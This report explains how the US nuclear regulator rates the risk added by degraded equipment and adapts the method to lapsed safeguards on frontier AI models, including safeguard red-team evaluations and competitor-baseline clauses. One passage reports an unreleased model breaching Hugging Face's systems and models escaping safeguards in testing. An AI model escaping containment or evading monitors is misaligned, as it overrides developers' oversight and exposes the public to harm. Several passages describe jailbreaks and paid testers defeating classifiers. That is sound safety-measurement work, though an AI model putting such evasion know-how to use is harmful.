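# Estimating the risk added by a degraded AI safeguard: the nuclear measure and its transfer to frontier AI

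## How the US nuclear regulator calculates the risk added by a finding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civil power reactors. Its inspectors sometimes find equipment that could not have done its job, and the NRC has to decide how serious the fault was even though no accident followed. For many such findings, it estimates how much more likely a severe accident became while the fault lasted, using a written method it has had since 2000. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, present a comparable problem. Developers protect these models with safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and a safeguard can stop working for weeks without any visible harm. To estimate the risk added by such a lapse, an analyst would need to know what the normal state was, how much protection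 was lost, for how long, and what harm could have resulted.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The method belongs to the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's programme for supervising operating reactors. Plant operators report performance indicators, such as the unavailability of safety systems, and NRC inspectors examine samples of equipment, procedures and records through the year. Each indicator and each finding receives a colour: Green, White, Yellow or Red. The NRC combines the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how much further attention a plant gets. Most plants need little further attention. According to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026), 90 of the 95 operating US reactors were in the highest performance category in the 2025 round.

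The NRC assigns a finding its colour through the Significance Determination Process. The current version of the governing inspection manual chapter, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), took effect on 18 May 2026. This revision came out of a wider effort to lighten the inspection programme, on which the NRC reported to Congress in July 2025. It changed only the criteria that separate minor issues from Green findings, leaving the method for anything that might rate above Green as it was.

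The calculation described here applies where a fault changes the chance that the reactor core is damaged. The process also covers emergency planning, radiation protection and security, each under its own appendix, and the frequency thresholds do not apply to all of them. In one emergency-planning case, the NRC issued a White finding because the operator had not dealt adequately with broken speakers in the plant's public address system.

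### Core damage frequency and the plant models

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. A CDF of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to one such accident in 100,000 years of operation. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated frequency of the subset of these accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. Neither measures deaths or illness, but the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Basis Document* (2006) describes both as surrogates for health effects, which the agency's safety goals address.

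Core damage is too rare to count at a single plant, so analysts calculate the core damage frequency (CDF) with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They start from initiating events, such as a pipe break or the loss of power from the outside grid. For each event, they work out which safety functions must succeed to prevent core damage and which combinations of failures, called cut sets, lead to it. A cut set's frequency is the yearly frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure in the set. The plant's CDF is the sum of the frequencies of all the cut sets.

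A hypothetical plant with a single cut set illustrates the arithmetic. The plant loses outside power 0.02 times a year. The first emergency diesel generator fails to take over in 5% of cases and the second in 10%, and in 10% of cases the crew cannot restore outside power in time. The CDF is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 10⁻⁵ a year. A real model contains many cut sets. It must also account for operator error and for common causes that disable both generators at once, which simple multiplication misses.

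The NRC keeps its own risk model of each plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, and runs it in a program called SAPHIRE. SPAR models represent individual components, with failure rates from industry-wide and plant-specific data. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) explains that SPAR models replaced an older set of plant notebooks and pre-solved tables, which gave only an order of magnitude and became outdated as operators modified their equipment. The NRC has benchmarked the SPAR models against the operators' risk models.

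An inspector first answers a series of screening questions about each finding, and one with little effect on risk is rated Green without a full model run. One question is whether the fault disabled one train of a multi-train safety system for longer than the plant's technical specifications allow. If it did, a detailed risk evaluation follows. The limit is 24 hours if the fault disabled two separate systems. The NRC acknowledges that the 24-hour limit rests on its analysts' judgement, with some support from a trial on the models of two plants. In that trial, a finding could exceed the Green threshold in only three days when a diesel generator and a service water pump in the other division were both out of service.

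Screening could miss a serious fault at the first step. When the NRC designed the screening questions, it tested them on the accident precursors it had identified for 1996, and all of the risk-significant at-power cases advanced to further evaluation. The staff have since reworded some questions and added others, but did not think the changes were large enough to warrant a second test. They can still run a detailed evaluation of a finding that would screen as Green.

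### The deficiency and the degraded condition

A degraded condition is the loss of some or all of a piece of equipment's function, such as when a pump will not start. The performance deficiency is whatever the operator did badly that led to that condition, such as failing to write an adequate maintenance procedure. The NRC describes the distinction as "subtle yet extremely important". The deficiency is the reason there is a finding, but the risk model has no entry for a bad procedure, so the analyst models the failed pump.

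Inspectors have to show that the deficiency was the proximate cause of the condition. The NRC uses "proximate cause" to mean a significant contributor, identified by reasonable judgement rather than a full root-cause analysis, which might take an operator months. The deficiency does not have to break a regulation. The NRC set out in 2006 that an operator can receive a finding for falling short of a standard it set for itself, if it had the chance to foresee or correct the problem.

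Sometimes a component fails even though the operator did everything properly. The NRC does not issue a finding in these cases, because its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) counts such failures as part of the baseline risk of running a large and complex plant. If the failures raise concern, the NRC is meant to use other procedures to examine whether its requirements are adequate.

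The analyst applies the same reasoning to everything else in the plant. If another pump was out for planned maintenance while the faulty one was not working, the analyst still gives the second pump its average availability rather than counting it as unavailable. NRC staff argued in 2006 that the rating would otherwise depend as much on the operator's proper maintenance as on its poor performance. The NRC also rates independent findings separately when they overlap in time. This is fair to the operator, but when a neglected pump, a random failure and a maintenance outage coincide, the rating of the neglected pump may greatly understate how close the plant is to an accident. The NRC accepts this, and looks at the full combination in other programmes, such as the one that decides whether to send a special inspection team.

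### From the failed component to ΔCDF

After defining the degraded condition, the analyst sets the component to failed in the model and recomputes the CDF. Suppose the second diesel generator in the invented plant is broken. Its failure probability goes from 0.10 to 1, and the CDF rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year. The higher figure is a rate, so it would describe the year's risk only if the generator stayed broken all year.

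The analyst therefore weights it by the exposure time, the period in which the equipment could not perform the function that the PRA assigns to it. Repair time counts, and the NRC has rules for dating the start and end. If f is the exposure time as a fraction of a year, the plant spent f of the year at the degraded level and the remaining 1 − f at the baseline:

CDF for the year = f × CDF degraded + (1 − f) × CDF baseline

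Subtracting the baseline leaves the increase, which the NRC writes as ΔCDF:

ΔCDF = (CDF degraded − CDF baseline) × f

The colour follows from the size of the increase. The manual chapter of May 2026 has these bands:

| Colour | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ | very low |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | low |
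| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | moderate |
| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ | high |

The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter than those for core damage, because such a release does far more harm to the public.

In the invented plant, the difference between the degraded and the baseline CDF is 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵, or 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If the generator was broken for 36.5 days, f is 0.1 and ΔCDF is 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. If it was broken for 73 days, f is 0.2 and ΔCDF is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. The finding changes from Green to White after about four days and to Yellow after a little over 40. It cannot become Red, because a full year of exposure would bring ΔCDF only to 9 × 10⁻⁵. Under this formula, a fault that raises the CDF by half as much can last twice as long and receive the same colour.

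The bands measure absolute increases. In the 36.5-day case, the plant's core damage frequency for the year almost doubled, from 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the result was White. If the frequency for the year rose fivefold at a plant with a baseline of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the result would still be Green, because the increase would be only 8 × 10⁻⁷. Picking a colour therefore requires the baseline as well as the ratio between the degraded and normal states.

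The NRC's 2021 basis document misprints the formula. It multiplies both terms of the weighted average by the "fraction of year of degradation exposure time", but the baseline term should be multiplied by the remaining fraction of the year. With the formula as printed, the 36.5-day example would give a yearly CDF of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and an increase of 10⁻⁶, which is Green instead of White. An exposure of 18 days would appear to make the plant safer than normal. The 2006 edition correctly weights the baseline term by the fraction of the year the component was available and the degraded term by the fraction it was unavailable.

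### Why a temporary fault gets a yearly figure

The NRC expresses a finding's effect as an increase in a yearly frequency, even though a generator that was broken for 36.5 days and then repaired adds nothing to next year's risk. The reason is partly historical. The NRC wanted inspection findings and performance indicators on one scale, and it had borrowed CDF and LERF from Regulatory Guide 1.174, its guidance on lasting changes to a plant's licensing basis. To set the upper thresholds for the indicators, the staff varied the parameter matching each indicator in a set of plant models until the CDF had risen by 10⁻⁵ or by 10⁻⁴ a year. Those two increases became the lines between White and Yellow and between Yellow and Red, and the NRC also used them for findings.

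The NRC also argued in 2006 that a time-limited fault points to an underlying weakness in how the operator works. Similar faults would be expected to recur at the same frequency if that weakness went uncorrected, so tolerating it would mean accepting a permanently higher CDF. This is more an assumption about operators than a result of the model, and elsewhere in the same document the staff describe the degradation behind a finding as temporary, remedied and not expected to recur. It seems safest to read ΔCDF as the risk that a past fault added, expressed in units that make it comparable with other entries in the Action Matrix, rather than as a prediction about next year.

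The figure is also much less exact than its notation suggests. The rating uses a point estimate, a mean with no indication of spread, which is partly why the NRC made each colour band an order of magnitude wide. The NRC asks its analysts for realistic assumptions. They may not choose a pessimistic value merely because the true one is uncertain, or use a pessimistic guess in one place to offset an optimistic one elsewhere. Where an assumption matters, they can vary it and see whether the colour changes. In one evaluation, an analyst raised the probability that the emergency diesel generators would fail while running, because they had run for longer than the 24 hours the model normally assumes. The result stayed on the same side of the threshold.

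A panel of NRC managers, the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel, decides any colour above Green, and it may weigh qualitative factors as well as the calculated risk. The NRC calls this "risk-informed" and contrasts it with "risk-based" decisions, which would follow from the numerical result alone. In the 2021 basis document, the staff warn that a deviation from the established guidance must not create a new colour threshold or serve as a precedent for later cases.

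### Incremental probability, and the rating of events

The NRC has an equivalent measure, incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP). It is the probability of core damage during the exposure time with the fault present, minus the probability over the same period without it. For the invented plant and an exposure of a tenth of a year, these probabilities are about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, so the ICCDP is 9 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing this by one year gives the earlier ΔCDF of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

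A short derivation in the 2006 document shows why the two agree. The cut sets fall into a group that does not involve the component and a group that does. Every cut set in the second group has the form x·y·z·U, where U is the component's unavailability and the other letters stand for the initiating event and the remaining failures. Call the contribution of the first group CDF₀. While the component works, U is 0 and the CDF is CDF₀. While it is broken, U is 1 and the CDF is CDF₀ + Σ(x·y·z). If the component was out for a time T₁ and available for a time T₀, with the two adding up to one year, the time-weighted average is

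CDF = CDF₀ + [T₁ / (T₀ + T₁)] × Σ(x·y·z)

This is the ordinary formula for CDF, with U replaced by the fraction of the year that the component was out. A single outage of 36.5 days is mathematically the same as an average unavailability of 10%. The derivation starts from a component that is always available, whereas a finding's ΔCDF starts from the normal baseline, in which the component already has a small chance of being out. In the invented plant, the two starting points give 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. The difference is close to zero for a component that is rarely unavailable.

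The probability form is more useful when a deficiency triggers an event instead of going unnoticed for weeks. The NRC's early guidance, *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000), excluded events from the process. It treats an event's significance as the probability that the core could have been damaged at that moment, given everything then known about the plant, whereas the rating of a condition covers all the initiating events that might have happened over a period, most of which did not. Later guidance includes events caused by an operator's own deficiency and uses ICCDP to rate them.

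To rate such an event, the analyst sets the frequency of the initiating event to 1, because it happened, and all other initiating events to zero. The analyst also enters equipment failures and operator errors that occurred during the event into the model as failures. The model then gives a conditional core damage probability for the event, usually over the 24 hours after it began. The ICCDP, which does not depend on exposure time, is this probability minus the baseline probability computed with the normal event frequency and failure rates.

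Rating a finding as an event can give a very different result from rating it as a condition. Suppose a maintenance crew cuts off outside power by mistake in the invented plant, while both generators are in their normal condition. The conditional probability is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Subtracting the baseline of 10⁻⁵ leaves 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is Red, although nothing was broken beforehand. A real plant has other ways of keeping the core cool, so the figure would usually be much lower, but the example shows why an analyst must decide early whether the finding is a condition or an event.

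The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2022) contains a finding of this type. An operator at the Pennsylvania plant was responding to the loss of one of two power supplies to the reactor protection system. There was a version of the procedure adapted to that situation, but the operator used an unmarked general copy and followed a step that said to open the breakers of the working supply. Unit 2 shut down automatically and lost its normal means of removing heat, so the emergency cooling systems had to maintain the water level and pressure. The NRC gave the finding a preliminary rating of White.

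### Water in a diesel generator at Hope Creek

A case from 2025 shows how the calculation works when a fault develops over weeks. At the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey, operated by PSEG, water was leaking into the lubricating oil of one of the emergency diesel generators, labeled "D". These generators supply the safety equipment when the plant loses outside power, so a broken one makes accidents that begin with such a loss more likely.

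The NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) reports that the pressure difference across the oil filter was 13 pounds per square inch during a routine test on 23 January 2025. It was normally about zero, and the test procedure called for a written notification above 10. Staff marked the test as satisfactory. Three days later, an alarm led operators to drain half a litre of free water from a connected oil tank. A supervisor suggested sampling the engine's main oil supply but dropped the idea after talking to the shift manager. Just after midnight on 27 January, PSEG took a second generator, the "A" machine, out of service for planned maintenance.

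On 31 January an alarm sounded for a high pressure difference across the D generator's oil filter, and PSEG declared the generator inoperable. At about midday, the laboratory result from the test eight days earlier showed nearly 36,000 parts per million of water in the oil, against PSEG's own fault limit of 1,000. With two generators out, the plant's licence conditions required it to restore one within two hours or begin shutting down. The NRC granted temporary relief from that requirement in the evening, and the A generator came back a few minutes later. PSEG returned the D generator to service on 9 February but had not identified the cause with high confidence. Water appeared again on 19 February. It was coming from the packing in an oil heat exchanger, and the generator was properly back in service on 4 March.

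The NRC identified the performance deficiency as PSEG's failure to identify and correct the water intrusion promptly. The degraded condition was a generator that the inspectors judged would probably not have performed its safety function. Planned maintenance on the second generator would normally stay in the baseline, but PSEG had decided to begin it despite clear signs of trouble in the D generator, and the NRC attributed this second degraded condition to the same deficiency.

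The finding did not screen out as Green, and the inspectors passed it on for a detailed risk evaluation. The NRC proposed White on 7 August 2025. On 4 September it issued a notice of violation with the White finding, which it described as having low-to-moderate safety significance. On the core damage scale, White means a ΔCDF above 10⁻⁶ and no higher than 10⁻⁵ a year.

Working backwards from the colour gives a rough size for the increase in CDF, although the result is an illustration and not the NRC's estimate. From the failed test on 23 January to the final repair on 4 March is 40 days, an f of about 0.11. If the generator was useless throughout, and if ΔCDF determined the colour, the plant's CDF was on average between roughly 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year higher than normal during that time. The increase would not have been even, because the A machine was also out for almost five days, and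 each of those days would have added more risk than the others. The true exposure time also depends on when the water first made the generator unreliable, which may not be the day on which somebody measured the problem.

An older case has a more definite duration. At the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina, a valve on the discharge side of the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump was closed by mistake for 48 days in August and September 2000, which left the system unable to work. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* records a preliminary rating of Yellow and a final rating of White. Forty-eight days give an f of 0.13, so on the current thresholds the border between White and Yellow lies at a CDF increase of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year while the valve was closed. Even when the dates are firm, an operator and the NRC can disagree about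 the size of that increase, which depends on the model and on what the crew could have done to recover. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) lists another White finding at the plant, for improper maintenance of the same type of pump.

### Safeguards, safeguard evaluations and uplift

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps a model's dangerous capabilities from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it: classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, monitoring of how people use the model, bans on abusive accounts, and containment, which limits what a model can reach when it acts on a computer.

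In a safeguard evaluation, paid testers try to get past these measures and obtain the help the developer meant to withhold. The time, skill and number of attempts they need indicate how much protection the safeguards provide.

Uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of causing a given harm. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in an attack using only other resources, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with the model's help, the uplift is 2 in 1,000.

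## Defining the AI finding and the state it is compared with

No regulator appears to have published a measure like ΔCDF for AI safeguards, but an analyst can assemble one from existing risk models of AI misuse and tests of safeguards. The analysis starts with a finding, which is a shortcoming in a developer's performance that an inspector judges more than minor. If an engineer forgets to switch a classifier back on after an update, the forgotten step is the deficiency and the inactive classifier is the degraded condition.

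The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, could issue such findings, as could auditors acting under Illinois SB 315. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not how well its safeguards worked.

### The formula for incremental risk

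Incremental risk is the expected harm with the safeguard degraded minus the expected harm with it intact:

Incremental risk = T × A × (p degraded − p intact) × H

T is the exposure time in years. A is the number of serious harmful attempts per year, where an attempt means that someone sets out to do grave damage and turns to the model for help. Most forbidden questions come from curious users and do not count. The chance that an attempt ends in harm is p, and H is the harm per successful attempt, in deaths, dollars or another stated unit.

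Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model in attacks on companies, and each success costs the victims $5 million. With the safeguard intact, 1.1 attempts per 1,000 succeed; with it degraded, 3 per 1,000 do. If the safeguard was degraded for 36.5 days, T is 0.1 and the lapse added 0.1 × 20 × 0.0019, or 0.0038 expected successful attacks. At $5 million each, the incremental risk is $19,000.

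The chance that an attacker succeeds, p, differs from the share of requests that get past a filter, because an attacker who gets past it can still fail and a blocked attacker can still succeed by other means. If q is the chance of success without the model's help, s the chance of getting past the safeguard and u the uplift, then p = q + s × u. The difference in p between the two states is therefore the change in s multiplied by u. In the invented case, q is 1 in 1,000 and u is 2 in 1,000. The intact safeguard lets through 5% of attackers and the degraded one lets through all of them, so p rises by 0.95 × 0.002, or 0.0019.

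A corresponds to the frequency of initiating events in the nuclear calculation, and p to the failures that must follow. H has no nuclear counterpart, because the NRC's measure stops at core damage. The formula assumes the same number of attempts in both states. If word of the lapse attracts more attackers, the analyst has to multiply A by p separately for each state before subtracting.

Some safeguards limit what the model itself can do, and A has a different meaning for these. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the breach as one of several incidents in which models escaped their safeguards during testing. For a containment or monitoring failure, A is the number of times a year that the model takes an action that would do serious harm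 if nothing stopped it, and p is the probability that the action gets through and does that harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. If one layer fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. Losing a monitor can therefore raise H as well as p, because the harm continues for longer before anybody intervenes. The analyst then needs p × H for each state. It is also harder to estimate A for AI models than for human attackers. Copies of a model share tendencies, so many of them may attempt the same thing at once, and an average yearly rate describes that pattern badly.

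### Why the reference is the same model

The reference state is the same model with the same users over the same period, but with its safeguard working as the developer had specified or committed to. This corresponds to the NRC's normally functioning plant. Most published work on AI uses other baselines because it estimates how much risk a model adds to the world, whereas a finding concerns the risk added by one lapse.

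A common baseline is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then calculates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for specific scenarios, such as ransomware against a small company. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines AI's marginal risk as the threats it creates or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods.

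Other baselines include some AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the models available at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models whose weights anyone can download with existing tools and proprietary models, but finds that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

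The choice of reference can change the result tenfold. The table compares the invented lapse, in which 3 in 1,000 attempts succeed while the safeguard is off, with four references. The figures for the other two models are also invented.

| Reference | Successes per 1,000 attempts in the reference state | Increase attributed to the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Developer's previous model, unguarded | 1.8 | 1.2 |
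| Competitor's model, unguarded | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Same model, safeguard intact | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The first and last rows are close only because the intact safeguard in this example is effective. If it let through half of all attackers, the intact figure would be 2 per 1,000 and the lapse would add 1, while the no-AI comparison would still give 2. The no-AI comparison attributes to the lapse some risk that the developer had already accepted when it released the model. Comparing with the previous model combines the effect of the lapse with the effect of capability gained since then. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes, but a sandbox that worked last month still provides an intact state.

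Keeping the model fixed also makes ratings more consistent. The NRC judges the objectivity of its process by whether different people reach the same result from the same inputs and assumptions. If the reference were a competitor's model, the same lapse would be rated lower in a month when a competitor had released a dangerous model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, whatever the reference state, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A separate question is whether anyone can know the absolute increase without knowing the absolute level of risk.

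### The dispute over competitor baselines

The competitor baseline has had the most practical influence, because developers have written it into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

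Anthropic and OpenAI had the most direct clauses, which let each company lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. Google DeepMind could relax security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Meta's critical threshold covered only threat scenarios that would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

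Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation, and OpenAI wrote that a less careful developer would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. These reasons have some merit, because an expensive filter may protect very few people if an equally capable, unprotected model is easily available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, adds that a fixed historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable on its own, add up to a large one.

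Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish that lowering its safeguards is harmless. It would have to show that a rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker protections, and that the total risk would not meaningfully rise. Even a model's developer can find its capability difficult to judge. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's protections are harder to judge, because rivals keep some of them confidential and a model's behaviour does not reveal them all.

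Even with perfect information, total risk from misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. GovAI's researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed, so a second unprotected model adds to them. For loss of control, two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster could double the probability, and they might also interact. The researchers also worry that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone, and they doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

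Comparisons with earlier releases can have a similar effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially as more models come out each year. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the related point that, without a shared baseline, risk can rise across the industry even if no single company's assessment shows it.

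Some critics reject the reasoning outright. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, another laboratory's equal carelessness does not excuse it. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, depending on who counts, so one developer's share of the risk can hardly be small enough to make an unacceptable total acceptable. A developer can also stay under any limit on marginal risk by adding the risk in smaller steps.

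The point about shares is not quite right arithmetically, because several developers may be risking the same disaster. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing it, the total risk is 87.5%, and the third adds only 12.5 percentage points, or a seventh of the total. At 1% each, the third adds almost exactly a third. This doesn't help defenders of the marginal measure much, because the discount to a developer's contribution is largest when the overall danger is greatest.

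Anthropic's policy has changed since GovAI's analysis, and the version in force since July 2026 no longer contains the clause on lowering its required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It may still use a marginal risk argument to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, but it must then describe how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what part the comparison played. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

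OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. To use it, the company must rigorously confirm the other developer's release and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios. It does not seem to have published a replacement by mid-November.

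Competitors' models still affect the estimate for a finding because they influence what a blocked attacker does next. The invented case put p intact at 1.1 per 1,000 by assuming that blocked attackers fall back on tools without AI. If they all moved to the competitor's unguarded model, p intact would be about 2.8 per 1,000 and the lapse would add only 0.19. If half of them moved, it would add about 1.05. Using the competitor's model as the reference is nearly the same as assuming that everyone switches. With the intact reference, the analyst has to state what share switch and give evidence for it, and GovAI's conditions about awareness and ease of switching are useful for this.

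### Deficient performance and ordinary risk

The NRC's rule that only deficient performance leads to a finding would also separate two ways an AI safeguard can fail. If a new jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to give help it should refuse, defeats a classifier that the developer had tested, maintained and monitored as promised, the extra risk belongs to the baseline. If the developer left the classifier off after an update, that failure is a finding.

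Many cases will lie between these. For example, a developer may receive a report of the new jailbreak and do nothing for two months, although its policy promises a fix within a week. The first week would still count as baseline risk, and the deficiency would begin when the fix was due. This follows the NRC's condition that the operator must have had a chance to foresee or correct the problem.

The rule transfers imperfectly because attackers look for weaknesses, whereas pump failures are not deliberate. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse adequate but gives no guarantee against attackers who continually adapt. New attacks raise p intact, which can make a lapse look less serious. In the invented case, suppose a new jailbreak raises the intact pass rate from 5% to 50%. Leaving the safeguard off then adds 1 success per 1,000 attempts instead of 1.9,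 so the lapse looks about half as serious even though the public is at greater risk than before. An analyst should therefore use the attacks available during the exposure time and report the intact level beside the increase.

The rule leaves out the baseline risk. For a reactor, regulators have approved that risk through licence conditions and safety rules, but few such requirements exist for AI safeguards. A developer with a weak filter that always works as designed would receive no findings, and the lack of findings would not show whether the filter was good enough.

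### When nobody specified what "intact" means

To calculate p intact, an analyst needs to know how well the safeguard was supposed to work. Anthropic's policy sets a partial standard for chemical and biological misuse by requiring classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced with its stricter protections. Anthropic also commits to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. An inspector could hold Anthropic to these commitments. But the classifier standard is relative, so someone would have to test the older system to derive a pass rate from it.

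Other safeguards may have no stated level of performance. Williams and colleagues observe that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own mitigations, so it is unlikely that every safeguard has a target. The best substitute is probably the safeguard's measured performance in the last test before the fault. Nuclear risk models similarly take their failure rates from operating experience rather than the manufacturer's promises. If no test exists, the analyst could restore and test the old configuration afterwards, provided the developer kept a copy.

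Comparing a partly degraded safeguard with its promised performance can give a different answer from comparing it with its last measured performance. Suppose a developer promised that its filter would miss no more than 1% of attacks, the last test found a miss rate of 5%, and a faulty update raised it to 8%. The miss rate is then 7 percentage points above the promised limit, but the update caused only 3 of them. The other 4 come from an older shortfall, which may deserve its own finding with an earlier start date. The analyst should say which standard applies, because otherwise a developer that promises little will look better than one that sets a demanding target.

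If a developer deliberately lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause and announces the new level, that level becomes the commitment against which later findings would be measured. An AI regulator would need an equivalent of the NRC's guidance on lasting changes to a plant, so that a permanent reduction is assessed against the old level before the new one becomes the baseline. Anthropic similarly distinguishes ongoing changes from temporary ones, and undertakes to make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk.

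### Two faults at the same time

The NRC rates overlapping findings separately, each as if the other fault were absent. When safeguards back each other up, this can hide most of the risk.

If two independent filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both. If either filter alone fails completely, the pass rate rises to 10%, an increase of 0.09. If both fail, every attack gets through, an increase of 0.99. Rating the two failures as separate findings gives 0.09 each, or 0.18 in total. Neither rating includes the remaining 0.81, which arises only when both filters fail at once.

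If an analyst instead rated each fault as though the other were present, each would raise the pass rate from 0.10 to 1, and the two ratings would sum to 1.80, although the actual increase is 0.99. Averaging the two methods would give each fault 0.495 and the correct total, but a developer could then fairly object that its rating for one fault depended on another.

The rating depends heavily on what caused the faults. If one bad configuration change disabled both filters, the NRC's approach is to treat the faults as the result of a single deficiency and rate their combined effect, 0.99. If two teams made unrelated mistakes in the same week, there are two findings of 0.09 each, even though attackers face no working filter in either case. The NRC combines separate findings in its Action Matrix. Without an equivalent for AI, an assessor who rates overlapping findings separately should also publish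 the combined increase for the days when both safeguards were down.

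## Measuring how much protection the safeguard lost

In the invented lapse, the intact safeguard let through 5% of serious attackers and the degraded one let through all of them. For a real finding, an analyst would have to measure both shares. Usage logs are weak evidence, because a capable attacker tries to look like an ordinary user. A safeguard evaluation gives better evidence because it measures how long testers need to get past the safeguard. The longer they need, the more attackers would give up before succeeding.

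### How a safeguard evaluation works

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed design for such a test in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so it offers a procedure but no results.

Experts on the type of attack first write a representative set of the harmful requests an attacker would need to make. This is difficult when many routes lead to the same harm, so the paper suggests choosing requests that are unusually easy to get answered, or close to legitimate ones. If testers cannot get those answered, attackers probably cannot get the harder ones answered either.

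The developer then recruits testers with at least the means of the attacker it is worried about, in this case a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Testers get a budget, the internet, other AI models and any jailbreaks for sale, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as an outsider could. Some are contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who earn a wage plus a bonus for results. Others join through a public bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. No tester should own shares in the developer, because they would gain if the test found the model safe to release.

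Testers may rephrase or split up requests and attempt them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the total time someone needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

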